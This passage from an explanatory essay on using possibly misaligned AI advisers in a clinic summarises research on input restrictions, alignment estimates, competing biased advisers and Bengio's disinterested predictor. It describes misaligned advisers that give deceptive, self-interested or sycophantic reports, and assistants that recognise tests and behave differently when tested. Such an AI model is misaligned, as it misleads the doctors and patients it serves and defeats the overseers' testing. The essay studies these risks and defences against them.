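| 10 treatments | +10 | −10 |
| 10 treatments and only the blood test | +10 | about −6 |

With a limit of 10 treatments, a clinic that gives the worst case 60% of the weight would value the system at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 and reject it. With the restricted inputs, the value is about +0.4, so the clinic would use the system.

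The blood test works well because it can identify patients who will clearly benefit but not patients who clearly won't. Fudenberg and Liang show that this kind of restriction is right when fewer than half of patients would benefit. If most patients would benefit, the clinic should instead let the system identify those who clearly won't, while limiting how well it can identify those who clearly will.

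They also work out which patients to use the system for. In their example, a treatment helps 44% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75, and 10% of those over 75. As a clinic becomes more cautious, it should stop using the system for the oldest group first and the youngest group last. Restricting the system's inputs can ensure that even a badly chosen patient has a fair chance of benefiting when nearly half the group would benefit, but it can't offer much protection when only one patient in ten would.

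Comparing a system's claims with known totals is a weaker safeguard. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) give the example of a treatment that 40% of patients need. Suppose that out of 100 patients, only the 40 who need it have a certain marker. A misaligned system reports that none of those 40 need the treatment and that two thirds of the other 60 do. The reported total is still 40, so the clinic has no reason to suspect the report. It then treats the 60 patients without the marker, none of whom need it.

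The main practical difficulty with restricting inputs is finding out how much they reveal. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the clinic can set that amount precisely, and leave open how to do it with real data. A doctor's free-text notes could contain almost anything, so a clinic that feeds them to the system can't be confident of any limit on what the system learns.

### Where the probability of alignment comes from

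Dworczak and Smolin take the probability of alignment as given, but a clinic would have to estimate it. In the coding-assistant example from the previous section, the estimate after 1,000 passed tests depended on how many of them a misaligned assistant would recognise as tests, which the clinic can't observe. The probability of alignment was almost 100% if it would recognise none, 73% if it would recognise 90%, and 50% if it would recognise all of them. In the X-ray example, the doctor should trust reports between about 1% and 99% at the first probability, only those between 37% and 63% at the second, and none at the third.

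A single probability also hides differences between decisions. The clinic's adviser might be reliable on everything except drugs that carry a fee, so a separate estimate for each kind of decision would be more useful. Swap tests could show which estimates should be lower.

Fudenberg and Liang ask the clinic to choose a weight for the worst case instead of estimating a probability. This avoids false precision, but two sensible managers could choose different weights and reach opposite decisions about the same system. The model also covers only a single round of decisions. A real clinic learns from its patients' outcomes, so it might start with a very low limit on treatments and raise it as evidence accumulates. Fudenberg and Liang leave this for future work, noting that early use would provide some evidence about the system's alignment but risk early harm.

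### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

An adviser with a commercial interest isn't trying to hurt anyone, and over the same 1,000 decisions it lost 5,000 points, all in serious cases, compared with 9,500 for an adviser that was always wrong. If the clinic knew that this was the only kind of misalignment it faced, following the advice would beat giving everyone B whenever the adviser was more than 20% likely to be aligned, compared with a worst-case threshold of 58%. A clinic that also knew which cases carried the fee would lose nothing if it followed the advice in the minor cases and gave B to every serious patient.

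Dworczak and Smolin use the worst case because the decision-maker may be unable to rule out any particular output, not because they assume that misaligned AI is hostile. That seems reasonable when a clinic has no idea what interest might be shaping the advice. Once it has good evidence of a particular interest, planning for a hostile adviser wastes a lot of useful advice.

In another respect, the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that the adviser can't affect the doctor's own evidence. The data analysts who worked with a coding agent often repeated its arguments as their own reasons. If a doctor talks to the system before examining the patient, the "independent" estimate of 30% may already reflect the system's influence, and discounting the report will not remove it. Doctors could reduce this problem by writing down their own estimate before seeing the advice.

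### When a misaligned assistant helps

A misaligned assistant can improve decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that shorten a list of options for a person who makes the final choice but sometimes misjudges which option is best.

In one example, a driver called Alice has three routes, and only the best has any value to her. Choosing alone, she picks the best route 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best for it 10% of the time. A navigation app then offers her only the best and the worst route. She never confuses those two, so she is always right. The app is misaligned because it ranks the worst route above the second-best. An app that shared her ranking would offer the two best routes, and she would still be wrong 10% of the time.

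Similarly, if a fee on a plainly unsuitable treatment C led a clinic's system to list A and C but not B, a doctor who tends to confuse A with B would choose better than before. But if the fee led the system to leave out A, the doctor could never choose it. An assistant that always produces an easy choice but sometimes drops the best option would help Alice only if it kept that option more than 90% of the time.

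Song and colleagues conclude that misalignment can help when the assistant's mistakes differ from the person's, are not too harmful, and make the best option easier to recognise. This is a good reason not to judge an assistant only by how closely its ranking matches the user's, but it gives little reason to seek out a misaligned one, because an aligned assistant that knew which routes Alice confuses could deliberately leave out the second-best one.

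### Consulting several advisers

Consulting several copies of one adviser doesn't help, since they share the same objective. Advisers with different interests may be more useful. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that competition between misaligned advisers can sometimes serve a user as well as one aligned adviser would.

The condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' objectives comes close to the user's. Suppose one company makes drug A and another makes drug B, and each sells an adviser that values the patient's health but adds 10 points for its own company's drug. Averaging the two objectives with equal weights gives the patient's health plus 5 points for either drug. Since both drugs get the same 5 points, the average ranks them as the doctor would.

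In one version of the model, the doctor tries every adviser and then uses only the one that produces the best results. If even that adviser served the doctor badly, a switch to honest advice would raise the average of the two companies' payoffs, so at least one company would gain by offering honest advice and winning the doctor's business. Because of this competition, the doctor ends up doing about as well as with an aligned adviser.

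The condition fails if the companies' interests don't cancel out. Neither company gains when the doctor prescribes a cheap generic drug or nothing at all, so every average of their objectives still favours A and B over these options. Collina and colleagues say their drug example requires all the relevant companies to take part, and there may be no company with an interest in promoting some good options.

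Their experiments suggest that the condition is easier to meet than aligning a single model. In one, they used a language model with a carefully written prompt to stand in for a person judging the ethics of 1,000 situations, and reworded the prompt to create up to 100 imperfect imitations. The best weighted mixture of the imitations matched the original much better than any single imitation. They found the same pattern with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion polls. But the researchers already knew the judgements they were trying to match when they chose the weights. The result shows that a good mixture exists, but in the theory users benefit from it only through competition between the advisers.

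Competition also works only if doctors choose advisers by their results. In the experiments described earlier, people often rated misaligned advisers as helpful and preferred sycophantic ones. If clinics renewed subscriptions based on satisfaction surveys, companies would compete to please doctors, and patients might be worse off. A clinic would need to compare advisers by patient outcomes, or at least on past cases where it knows the right answer.

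The choice is often between an adviser that knows more and one that is better aligned. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) analyse this choice for a political leader and find that adding the better-aligned adviser can make the better-informed one less honest.

To illustrate, suppose the clinic's ideal dose is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The clinic has one test result, either "high" or "low", and the chance of "high" equals the ideal dose. The informed adviser has a second result of the same kind but aims for a dose 0.12 above the ideal.

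When the clinic consults only this adviser, changing the report from "low" to "high" raises the dose by 0.25. If the adviser's result is "low", an honest report leaves the dose 0.12 below the adviser's target, on average, while a false one leaves it 0.13 above. The adviser therefore reports honestly. Suppose the clinic also consults an aligned adviser whose own result is wrong one time in ten. With more evidence available, each report changes the dose less, and a false "high" from the first adviser now raises it by only about 0.22. That leaves the dose about 0.10 above the first adviser's target, which is closer than an honest report would bring it, so the first adviser lies.

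If the informed adviser's bias is small, the clinic should consult both advisers, provided the cost of consulting them is low enough. If the bias is somewhat larger, the clinic should drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one honest. If the bias is larger still, the clinic should use only the aligned adviser. Migrow and colleagues find that when the decision-maker is unsure how biased the informed adviser is, a greater chance that this adviser is aligned can justify consulting both.

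The effect depends on the informed adviser anticipating the second opinion. A clinic that used a frozen model with no information about the other adviser would avoid this problem, at least until the developer retrained the model. Subtracting a known bias from the dose likewise works while the model stays frozen.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this predictor *disinterested* because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. In a clinic, it would estimate the chance of recovery on A and on B, and the doctor would choose.

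One of the design's two main features is its training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue a drug advertisement in the same style. The predictor's data would instead record that the manufacturer claimed drug A was better, and the predictor would separately estimate whether that is true. It would learn to explain the claim, and training would not reward imitating it.

The other feature is *consequence-invariant training*, in which the effects of using a prediction never influence which version of the predictor the training favours. The developer could not reward answers that led to sales, or keep the version that doctors liked best. Patients' outcomes could enter a later training set as facts but not as rewards. This would prevent fees or ratings from creating a misaligned objective through training. The predictor could still forecast what would happen if a doctor acted on its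 answer.

Removing the reward doesn't prove that a harmful predictor can't arise by accident. For this, Bengio and colleagues give a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training begins, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with about the same training score. C is how much training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure either quantity for a real system. It argues that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that C should be small because nothing in training rewards that coordination.

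The argument is weaker for the kind of harm a clinic is most likely to face. Overestimating A equally for every patient is enough to produce a modest lean towards it, without elaborate coordination. Bengio and colleagues leave out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and they don't guarantee that the data contain enough information to recognise every danger. A predictor with no stake in the outcome could still overestimate A for older patients if it learned from trials of younger ones.

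Predictions can also make themselves come true. If the predictor reports that a patient will probably abandon treatment B, the clinic may offer less support, and the patient may then give up. If it reports that the patient will persevere, the clinic may offer more support, which might make that prediction true instead. Either prediction would then be accurate, so people can't use accuracy to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues would have a separate program choose using written criteria that people can inspect, but whoever writes the criteria can still make them favor a particular interest.

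Raymond D, commenting on an earlier description of the proposal, objects that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as persistent goals. Bengio and colleagues reply to similar worries that a harmful hidden goal would have to appear in the predictor's explanations or in a pattern of inaccurate predictions, and that such patterns should be rare. They acknowledge that the explanations might never include some of the predictor's internal information, so the problem remains partly open.

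*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that the approach would be both unsafe and uncompetitive. It warns that the predictor might answer a question about how to cure cancer with a plan that involves building a dangerous agent. It also argues that a system that can't act will struggle to learn what causes what and fall behind systems that can experiment. A commenter replies that basic assumptions, such as that causes come before effects, can make up for much of this disadvantage. The objection about causes seems less serious in medicine, where people have already run many randomised trials and published the results. The worry about competitiveness is harder to dismiss, because a clinic may well prefer a more capable adviser with a small risk of misalignment.

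The proposal is also far from finished. The paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve but gives no complete method. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio, training such a system from scratch at full scale would be expensive, and LawZero has raised about $35 million. In the near term, the predictor could check other AI systems by estimating whether a proposed answer or action would cause a specified harm.

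An organisation could misuse even a predictor that worked as intended. A manager with a supply contract could build a program that asks the predictor about treatments A and B but never about a newer one, and then shows the doctor honest estimates for both.
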